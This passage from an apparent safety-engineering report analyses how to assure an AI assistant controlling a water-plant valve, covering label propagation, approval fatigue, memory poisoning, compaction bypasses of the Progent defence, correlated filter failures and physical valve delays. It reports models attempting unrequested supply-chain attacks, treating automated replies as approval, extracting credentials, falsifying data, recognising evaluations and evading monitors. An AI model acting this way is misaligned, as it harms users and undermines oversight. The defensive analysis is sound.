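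The leak depends on B's answer being accurate, and would close if B published the result of a coin toss instead. If a secret message reaches B just before the stop signal, B has no time to even out the count by sending another message, so the secret message changes what B publishes. McCullough's stronger condition, restrictiveness, rules this out. Roughly, it requires that a secret input make no difference to what a component can do publicly from that moment on, whatever input comes next. McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

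McLean also studied separability, which requires any possible secret history to be compatible with any possible public one. Composition preserves this property too, but it rules out something many plant operators would want, an audit file that records public events and goes out on a secret channel.

#### Feedback

A and B send messages to each other, and this feedback causes the trouble. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are composed without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. McLean found that his version of McCullough's original condition still holds when one system's output feeds a second, but not always when the second also feeds the first.

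The engineers' diagram may omit feedback. In another example from UC Davis, two writers, numbered 0 and 1, each put messages into their own small buffer and must wait whenever it is full. A reader receives a secret bit and empties the buffer of the writer with that number. That writer then finishes its cycle and publishes its number. This makes the secret bit public, even though the reader has no output and the writers have no input. At the plant, a full message queue could create the same kind of channel.

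Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can form an insecure system when they run side by side, even if each satisfies the condition that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce.

The same mathematics applies to trust if "untrusted" replaces "secret". Suppose the assistant writes notes in a maintenance log, a scheduling program reads the log, and the assistant later reads the schedule. Because this creates feedback, proving separately that outsiders' text cannot influence each program's trusted output may not prove it for the combined system. Claim 1 doesn't have this problem because it concerns single executions and one enforcement point.

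### How labels spread

More sources also mean more work for the operator, who had to approve every valve action in the proof of concept. Suppose the plant relaxes this rule for the deployment. The enforcement software issues the approval code itself if everything an action depends on has a trusted label, and requires the operator's approval only for other actions. Claim 1 can still be proven, but the proof must also assume that text from outsiders always has an untrusted label.

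Because labels combine, an action needs approval if any source it reads contains outside text. If each source contains outside text in 10% of actions, independently of the others, an action that reads *k* sources is free of outside text with probability:

*0.9ᵏ.*

With 200 actions a day and one eight-hour shift, the operator's work grows as follows.

| Sources read per action | Actions free of outside text | Approvals a day | Average time between requests |
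|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 81% | 38 | 12.6 minutes |
| 5 | 59% | 82 | 5.9 minutes |
| 10 | 35% | 130 | 3.7 minutes |
| 20 | 12% | 176 | 2.7 minutes |

No single source has become less trustworthy. With 20 sources, the plant has almost lost the benefit of its relaxed rule.

The number of approvals depends heavily on whether outside text reaches each source independently. Ten sources would still cause only 20 approvals a day if outside text always reached all of them at once, perhaps because a storm made all the contractors write in, but 200 if it never reached two at once. The engineers can measure how often sources overlap by recording labels for a few weeks before they turn on the approval rule.

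Labels can spread further through a language model's conversation. In Garby and colleagues' language LLMbda, a conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent in it, so after one untrusted message, everything the model produces in that conversation is untrusted. If the plant's assistant used a single conversation all day and read one mailbox, on average only about nine of the 200 actions would be free of outside text. The operator would have to approve the other 191 or so.

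LLMbda has two commands that limit this. One clears the conversation, and the other, "fork", makes a temporary copy of it for one task and then restores the original. The answer from the copy keeps its label, so an action based on outside text still needs approval, but the next action starts without that label. If each action ran in its own fork and read only two of the 20 sources, the operator would receive about 38 requests a day instead of 176. Forking doesn't help with an action that needs all 20 sources.

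### Approval fatigue

Going from 20 approvals a day to 176 doesn't affect Claim 1, but it undermines Claim 4, that the operator reads each request with care. If a careful reading takes three minutes, 20 requests take an hour and 176 take almost nine hours, which is longer than the shift.

Research in other fields suggests that people pay less attention well before they run out of time. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that, among 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's requested permissions when installing it.

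Anthropic wrote in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A user who approves everything would therefore almost always make the same choice as a careful one, and would seldom notice the difference. The figure doesn't show how many prompts users read, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Fatigue varies with the design. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, and through fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings. The wording, the number of clicks needed to dismiss a warning and the frequency of false alarms may all matter. None of these studies involved plant operators approving valve commands, so the plant can't take a failure rate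 from them.

An outsider can exploit the operator's workload. If one bad proposal arrives each day, an operator who misses 2% of them would approve one every 50 days on average, while one who misses 30% would approve one every three or four days. An outsider who can also send harmless messages could first increase the number of requests the operator has to review. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse 11 real attacks on AI agents and class two as exploiting a person as the weak link.

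### Memory and sources that write to each other

Some new sources work differently from a mailbox. For example, an assistant with persistent memory saves notes in one session and reads them in later ones. Suppose an outsider falsely writes on Monday that the sensor on tank 4 reads 20 litres too high, and the assistant saves this as a note. On Friday the control room asks for tank 4 to be filled. The request is genuine, but the note makes the assistant ask for 20 litres too much. If the note has lost its untrusted label, the software issues the approval code without asking anyone. The controller's fill limit would still apply, because it uses the sensor reading, not the note.

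A trial that resets the assistant before each run cannot reveal this problem, however many runs it includes, because no message can affect a later run. Attackers have already used the method. Christodorescu and colleagues include among their cases SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory in which injected instructions persisted into later conversations.

Studies of agents differ in how far they trust stored text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that most studies treat the databases from which an agent retrieves text as trusted, although some include attacks through them. Wang, Li and colleagues themselves classify such data as only partially trusted. PACE, the defence by Li and colleagues, labels memory records, web pages and tool results as untrusted, along with anything the system derives from them.

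Sources that write to each other cause a similar problem. If the plant's work-order system copies text from contractors' emails, a label based on the channel will mark that text as coming from a staff system. The engineers can keep the original label attached to copied text, or give the whole system the label of its least trusted writer. The second option is safer when they can't change the work-order software, but it sends more actions to the operator. The approval figures also assume that sources are independent, which copying undermines because the same message may appear in several of them.

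Searching for copied text cannot replace labels. Li and colleagues include a check that recognises protected data in a fixed list of encodings, but they acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and text split into pieces. It would therefore miss protected data from emails that a program summarised before storing.

Reviewing each source before connecting it doesn't remove the need for checks when the system acts. Li and colleagues describe two versions of an email tool with the same code and interface. One version's written instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to include a password. If a review gives both versions the same verdict, it can't justify removing the later checks from either. Li and colleagues prove this for any review that cannot distinguish a safe version from a leaking one, but the result doesn't apply to reviews that can.

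Their own defence therefore checks every tool call just before it runs. In a small search for ways around it, none of 30 attempts at actions outside the user's request succeeded. However, all their experiments used a more permissive configuration than the strict one their security theorem covers, and it can restore some blocked calls. The experiments provide evidence about the permissive version, but the theorem doesn't prove that version secure.

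### When software assigns the wrong label

Labels can also change without anyone connecting a new source. When a conversation becomes too long for a model, the surrounding software may have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software stored the summary as a message from the user.

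This matters for a defence such as Progent, which uses the user's request to determine which actions an agent may take. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Since the summary now counts as the user's request, Progent derives a new policy that permits exactly one payment, to the attacker.

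Fei and colleagues tested whether the summary's text or its label was responsible. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the same summary was marked as a tool result. In a larger set of 100 cases, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 with Progent and in 33 with no defence.

These figures come from a modified Progent, which derives a policy for every request instead of once per session. It was modified because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases under the original rule, compared with 41 under the new one. The main runs also used a small model to write the summaries. Stronger models usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user asked to pay the rent, and a notice gave a different account number from the user's. Policies based on a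 stronger model's summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

A better text filter can't fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any software that sees text but not who wrote it:

*chance of accepting a genuine record − chance of accepting a forged one ≤ d,*

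where *d* measures how well any test could tell the two kinds of record apart. If *d* is 10 percentage points and the plant's software accepts 95% of genuine contractor messages, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine message, *d* is zero and the software must treat them alike.

The proposed remedy records who wrote a message separately from its text. When a user's message arrives, the software adds a tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. After compaction, the agent may read the summary, but the component that sets permissions receives only the user's tagged messages, complete and in their original order. If a message is missing or altered, that component permits no actions. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from acting but cannot choose what it may do. No attack succeeded in 40 further runs with this remedy. The proof assumes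 that the software identifies the user correctly when a message first arrives and that the attacker cannot obtain the keys. The remedy also can't determine whether a document is genuine when the user relies on it for a detail such as an account number.

Whenever the water plant adds a new kind of source, some of the proof of claim 1 still holds, but the engineers have to check something new.

| New source | What the proof still covers | What needs a fresh check |
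|---|---|---|
| another mailbox of the same sort | any message, once it has the right label | the label, and the number of approvals |
| web pages | any text on them, if all of it is untrusted | the label, and the 98% in claim 2 |
| memory between sessions | notes that keep their labels | saving, loading and summarising; attacks spread over several sessions |
| a system that copies from other sources | text labelled by its least trusted writer | who can write to it, and any feedback |

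Most of these checks concern labels, and the plant needs them for claim 1 only because it let software issue approval codes. Under the original rule, the operator approves every action, so a wrong label cannot open the valve. But that rule produces 200 requests a day, even more than the 176 the operator receives with 20 sources.

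## What happens when models are added or replaced

The water plant tested its assistant with one language model, but the deployment will have three. One might read messages and propose fills, another might screen the messages for misleading instructions, and the third might plan maintenance. Suppliers will also occasionally replace the models with newer versions. These changes matter little for claim 1, but the 98% in claim 2 applies only to the model that the engineers tested.

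It also depends on the harness, the software that feeds text to the model, stores earlier steps and carries out its tool calls. The task and the attacker affect the result too, so a measured rate belongs to a combination of four things:

*rate = f(model, harness, task, attacker).*

### The same test with a different model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how often AI agents would attempt a supply-chain attack without being asked. In such an attack, someone slips malicious code into software that other people install. AISI gave the agents difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models made up the tools' responses, so the agents could not reach any real system.

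In tests that AISI published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a supply chain attack in 6.3% of runs and a pre-release version of the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this activity.

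The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's evaluation Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the other report's 29.2%, presumably because the two reports cover different runs or count attacks differently, and neither figure is Astra's attack rate in general.

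Astra often asked for permission before acting, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated. The model at the plant could make the same mistake with any approval it has to interpret, but the controller's approval codes don't depend on the model's interpretation.

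OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. In one, OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that the agents had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks. In another test, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Which model oversteps its limits more often therefore depends on the test.

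A new model can also increase the plant's risk even if the plant never runs it, because attackers may use it. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every run, while Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

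AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could break into any well-protected company. But if AISI had tested only Sol, it would have recorded that the network withstood every attack. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

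### The same model in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

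| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting has a large effect with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the effects of changes measured separately will add up.

Such scores are easy to compare unfairly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol's score improved when it kept its reasoning and used compaction.

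These scores measure problem-solving rather than safety, but safety measurements also depend on the harness. If the supplier updates the assistant's software so that it remembers its reasoning between messages, the plant still has the same model, but the 98% was measured on a system it no longer runs. Compaction could also introduce the fault that Fei and colleagues found, in which injected text reappeared as part of the user's request.

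A defence's results can also change with the model. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested it with a small open-weight model and found that the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2% (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026).

The choice of task can make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file. None combined strong security and explainability with high usefulness and speed. Many defences had looked effective on older benchmarks because they suppressed outside text, which those benchmarks seldom required the agent to use. The water-plant assistant needs outside text, so a defence that ignores it would be useless there.

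### Repeated attempts

A success rate for one attempt says little about an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. If the plant's model misses 2% of misleading messages and an outsider sends 35 of them, there is a better than even chance that the model will miss at least one.

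Real attempts are rarely independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which faced prompt injections during coding tasks:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate probably rises more slowly because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose one system in ten can be exploited by 10% of attempts, and the other nine can't be exploited at all. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, and even unlimited attempts would succeed against only one system in ten. But 100 attempts would almost certainly exploit the vulnerable system, and its owner may not know it is vulnerable.

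The same model can therefore have very different published figures. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used a different set of attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with Sol. Astra's failure rate of 0.21% per attempt on OpenAI's test would lead to only about 3% after 15 independent attempts, so the difference in attacks must also explain part of the gap.

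Attackers can also learn from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks did much worse against attackers who adapted to them. Those defences worked mainly by training the model or filtering its text. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which enforces its policy outside the model. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, no more often than the fixed attacks. They tested only one kind of adaptive attack on one weak model, and describe the result as "consistent with" the idea that outside enforcement is harder to defeat.

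### When two models miss the same thing

The plant's engineers might add a second screening model to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of misleading messages and their mistakes are independent, only 1% should get past both. But some messages may be difficult for both models, so the actual share could be higher.

Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this problem in 1985. They imagined choosing two programs at random from all the versions that developers might have written for the same task. Let *θ(x)* be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two independently chosen versions both fail on that input with probability *θ(x)²*. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

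*P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).*

*E[θ]* is the mean failure rate, and the variance, *Var(θ)*, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so two such versions can't do better than independence would predict. They match that prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose four-fifths of the misleading messages are easy to recognise and the rest are hard:

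| Messages | Share | One filter misses | Both filters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 80% | 2.5% | 0.0625% |
| hard | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| all | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Of the 3.25% of messages that both filters miss, 1 percentage point comes from the square of the mean miss rate and 2.25 points come from the variance in miss rate across messages. A third filter of the same kind would reduce the share that all three miss to about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent. An attacker who learns to write only the hard messages would get 16% of them past two filters.

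Filters can do better if they have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different development methods:

*P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).*

The covariance, *Cov*, is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier for the other. Suppose each filter still misses 40% of its hard messages and 2.5% of the rest, but a different fifth of the messages is hard for each filter. About 0.44% of messages then get past both filters, less than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee this result, because the companies may use similar training data and methods.

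#### Evidence from programmers and language models

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, which described how a simplified missile-defence system should decide whether to launch. The researchers ran each program on a million randomly generated cases.

Of the 27 programs in the experiment, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. A second version may still improve reliability, but engineers can't calculate the improvement by multiplying failure rates.

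Different language models also make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

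The plant's engineers can't put the 60% into the formula above because it isn't the probability that both models are wrong. To estimate that probability, they need to run both filters on the same misleading messages and count how many get past both. With 1,000 messages, they would expect about 33 to get past both if the joint miss rate is 3.25%, and 10 if the filters' mistakes are independent, so even a fairly small test could reveal the difference.

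The detection rate of a monitoring model also depends on the model it watches. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. If the plant replaced the assistant's model and kept the monitor, it would need to measure the monitor's detection rate again.

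### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Even a test with the right model and harness may give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, tested Astra before its release. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's written reasoning indicated that it was aware of the evaluation. For GPT-5.5, the share was 27.7% at the second-highest setting.

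In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the evaluation and the testing period was short.

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Its rate of misbehaviour in the remaining tests is then:

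*observed rate / (1 − a).*

If the plant observed misbehaviour in 1% of test runs and the model recognised half of those runs as tests, the rate in real use could be 2%. If it recognised 90%, the rate could be 10%. The engineers can't reliably measure the share of tests the model recognises, since it may recognise a test without writing this down.

Recognising a test can also make a model's result look worse, because the model may act recklessly if it thinks that nothing in the simulation is real. Astra often considered this possibility in AISI's supply-chain test, so the 29.2% figure may overstate what it would do elsewhere. But in a separate exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

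An agent can also pass a test in a way that the test's designers didn't intend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models attempted forbidden actions or shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's cybersecurity runs. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results. The plant would need a similar check, because a score alone doesn't show how a model reached it.

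#### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by starting from real work. In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations built from production traffic, the conversations people have with its models. The evaluators keep the earlier part of a conversation and let a new model write what comes next.

OpenAI used this approach to compare Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models:

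1. OpenAI restored the earlier conversation and the files the agent had been working on.
2. Each model continued the task from the same point, in the harness that OpenAI uses in production.
3. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and could run code in the restored files to make them more accurate.
4. A monitor classified any misbehaviour by type and gave it a severity from 0 to 4.

The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials,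 which could matter more to the plant than the lower total.

OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was. A judge model asked to pick the real continuation over one simulated with Astra chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than the 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model mentioned evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so the improvement isn't explained by cases where a model wrote that it recognized an evaluation.

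This comparison is better evidence about OpenAI's own coding agents than an artificial exercise, but OpenAI doesn't treat the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ. Each model also wrote only the final turn of a conversation, so the comparison may miss problems that develop over many turns.

The plant's engineers could use the same approach before they replace a model. They could keep the assistant disconnected from the valve, give the new model a few weeks of past messages and compare its proposals with the old model's. Those messages would still contain only situations and attacks that had already occurred.

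### Groups of agents

Testing each agent separately can also miss problems that appear when agents work together. Suppose the plant tests the model that reads messages and finds that it reports them accurately. The planning model passes its test because it carries out reasonable requests from the plant's other programs. Once the two are connected, an outsider can send a maintenance request, and the planner will receive it as a report from another program at the plant. Both models behave as they did in their tests, but the planner's test wrongly assumed that the other programs send only genuine requests.

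OpenAI has begun to test for unwanted communication between agents. In one experiment, an agent given a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the experiment to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

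OpenAI's experiments also don't measure communication between agents that work for the same user in the same harness, a case that resembles the plant. OpenAI did notice such communication in internal testing.

The number of connections can matter even if each agent is fairly resistant. Suppose each misled agent writes to *k* other agents, and each recipient follows the message with probability *q*. The first agent then misleads an average of:

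*R = k × q*

others. With *q* at 5% and two recipients, *R* is 0.1, so the message will usually go no further. With 30 recipients, *R* is 1.5, and the message can spread through a large group. The same 5% from a test of one agent is compatible with both outcomes.

This calculation assumes that agents respond independently. If they're all copies of one model, a message that misleads one may mislead nearly all of them. The engineers therefore need to test the agents connected together, with the same number of agents and the same permissions as in the planned deployment, and include messages from an agent that an attacker has already misled.

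### The four claims after a change of model

Claim 1 remains valid after a change of model if the operator still approves every action and the claim's four conditions still hold. If software issues some of the approval codes, labels must also remain intact when passed between models. The engineers should recheck any condition that they tested only by trying to break it, because a newer model might find a second route to the valve that an older one missed.

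Claim 2 no longer holds when models are added or replaced. The 98% figure is still accurate for the old model, but the engineers need to measure each new model in its own harness and count the messages that get past every filter.

For claim 3, the fill limit, the sensor's error and the valve's closing time don't depend on the model. The engineers can keep the sensor and valve measurements unless the new model changes how the plant uses the equipment, for example by requesting so many small fills that the valve wears out sooner.

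The software part of claim 4 also still holds, but the evidence about how carefully operators read proposals does not. A new model will describe its proposals differently and may make bad ones more convincing. If it makes fewer mistakes, operators may also get used to approving everything. The plant therefore needs to repeat the test with its operators.

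## What happens when actions become real

Suppose the water plant keeps its one mailbox and tested model, and replaces only the simulated valve with a real one. The messages and proposals stay the same, but some of the 3,000 clean runs could spill water if repeated with the real valve.

In the simulator, a stop command shut the valve completely after a tenth of a second, every time. Real equipment differs in ways the trial could not show:

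- delay: signals take time to arrive, and a motor takes time to turn;
- wear: seals harden and motors slow down, so last year's measurements may be wrong;
- saturation: the valve passes at most a certain flow, and asking for more changes nothing;
- partial execution: a valve can stick halfway, or a command can arrive while its confirmation gets lost;
- irreversible effects: nobody can reset a flooded room;
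- changes between check and action: the level that justified a command may have changed by the time the valve opens.

### Stopping the water in time

The tank holds 100 litres, and water enters at 2 litres a second. Water keeps entering after the level reaches the point where the controller should stop, until the valve is fully shut. If the total delay is *d* seconds, the controller must stop the fill at:

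*stop level = 100 − 2 × d.*

| | Total delay | Stop level | Highest level the tank can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated valve | 0.1 seconds | 99.8 litres | 100 litres |
| Real valve, new stop level | 4 seconds | 92 litres | 100 litres |
| Real valve, old stop level | 4 seconds | 99.8 litres | 107.8 litres |

The simulated runs could all pass with a stop level of 99.8 litres, but the same setting would flood the real plant whenever a fill reached the limit.

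The total delay includes more than the time the valve takes to close. Suppose the level sensor reports every half second, the controller needs 0.2 seconds, the network adds 0.3 and the valve takes 3 seconds to close. An engineer who used only the 3 seconds from the manufacturer's data sheet would set the stop level at 94 litres, and the tank could reach 102.

The formula also assumes full flow until the valve is shut. If the flow falls steadily over the 3 seconds of closing, only about 5 litres enter instead of 8, so the formula overestimates, which is safe. Higher water pressure makes the estimate too low. At 3 litres a second, 12 litres enter in 4 seconds, and a fill that stops at 92 litres ends at 104. The engineers therefore need the largest flow and the longest delay that can occur, not the averages. If one closing in 100 takes 6 seconds, and all 200 daily fills run up to the limit,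 the tank overflows twice a day on average.

The earlier proof of claim 3 kept 7 litres in reserve: 5 for the sensor's error and 2 for water that enters as the valve closes. Those 2 litres correspond to a total delay of one second. With a delay of 4 seconds the reserve has to be 13 litres, so the controller must stop when the sensor reads 87. The logic of the proof carries over, but the delay has to be measured again. If the engineers kept the old reserve, the tank could reach 106 litres.

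Even the new measurement can go out of date. At 200 actions a day, the valve moves 73,000 times a year. If wear adds one second to the delay, a stop level of 92 litres lets the tank reach 102 litres. The controller can time every closing and raise an alarm before the delay exceeds 4 seconds.

### Commands that only partly happen

A "valve closed" log entry may record only that the controller sent the command. If grit holds the valve slightly open and 0.1 litres a second leaks through, a tank with 8 litres of free space overflows after 80 seconds.

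For nuclear safety systems, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires software to check that a valve has reached either the open or the closed position within a fixed time. It recommends checking for "open and not closed" or "closed and not open". If each position has its own contact, a valve stuck halfway closes neither contact, and a signal from both means a contact is faulty. A water plant does not have to follow the nuclear rules, but it could use the same check.

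Saturation can mislead the assistant without causing an overflow. Suppose the controller opens the valve for 10 seconds to add 20 litres, but low pressure halves the flow, so only 10 litres enter. If the software reports the fill as complete, the assistant will plan the next one from the wrong level. The software should therefore report the measured change instead of the requested amount.

A lost confirmation creates a different fault. The controller carries out a 10-litre fill, the network drops its reply, and the assistant sends the command again. The plant's approval codes prevent a second fill because each code works for only one command. A simulator that always replies would not have tested this protection.

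Conditions can also change after a check. Suppose an operator sees 80 litres in the tank and approves a fill of 15. Before the valve opens, a colleague adds 10 litres by hand, so the approved fill would now take the tank to 105. The controller can catch this by reading the level again when it opens the valve and throughout the fill, but the level sensor would show nothing unusual if a maintenance worker had climbed into the tank since the approval. A code that expires after a minute shortens the time in which this can happen, but the plant also needs a physical lock that keeps the valve shut while anyone is inside.

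### Valves and sensors with software inside

The real valve and sensor may contain software of their own, because manufacturers are replacing conventional devices with smart ones that have a small processor. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software devotes a chapter to smart devices, partly because a supplier can make this change without the buyer noticing. It requires nuclear operators to have purchasing procedures that detect such changes, and to check that the devices they install are the same versions they assessed.

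The added software can be large. One smart sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had about 16,000 lines of code for measuring and another 100,000 for communicating over an industrial network. A supplier doesn't know where a buyer will use the device, so it cannot show that the device is reliable enough for that use. Buyers could examine the design themselves, but suppliers seldom let them.

The regulators therefore require, among other things, that the operator:

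- identify how the device can fail and what each failure would do to the plant;
- carry out checks that do not depend on the supplier;
- document the limits within which the device is acceptable, including its surroundings and maintenance;
- analyse the risk that several copies fail together.

The last requirement affects a plant that buys two identical level sensors so that one can check the other. Both run the same software, so the same fault can make both read low at once.

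Where a nuclear plant sets numerical reliability targets, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends that assessors examine a device more deeply as the target gets stricter. If the target allows more than one failure in 100 demands, they may not need the source code. At one in 100, they should normally analyse the code, but if the supplier refuses access, they can use statistical tests instead or, as a last resort, several different devices. At one in 1,000, they should analyse both the code and the circuits.

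If the water plant orders another valve for its second tank, the engineers can't apply the 4-second measurement to it just because it has the same product name. They have to compare the two valves' versions and configurations, and time the new valve at the water pressure it will operate under.

### Tool calls and tests that reached real systems

A language model acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out. A test that reads only the model's replies can miss unsafe calls. The GAP benchmark, published in 2026, provides evidence that safe text does not ensure safe tool calls. At the plant, the assistant could answer an outsider's message with a polite refusal and still send the controller a command to open the valve. A reviewer who scored only the reply would record a success, so the engineers also need to score the commands that reach the controller.

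Testers who use simulated equipment also assume that the agent cannot reach anything real, and in 2026 that assumption failed several times. One case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that evaluations it had thought were contained had reached real organisations, and AISI reported the same about its own evaluations in August.

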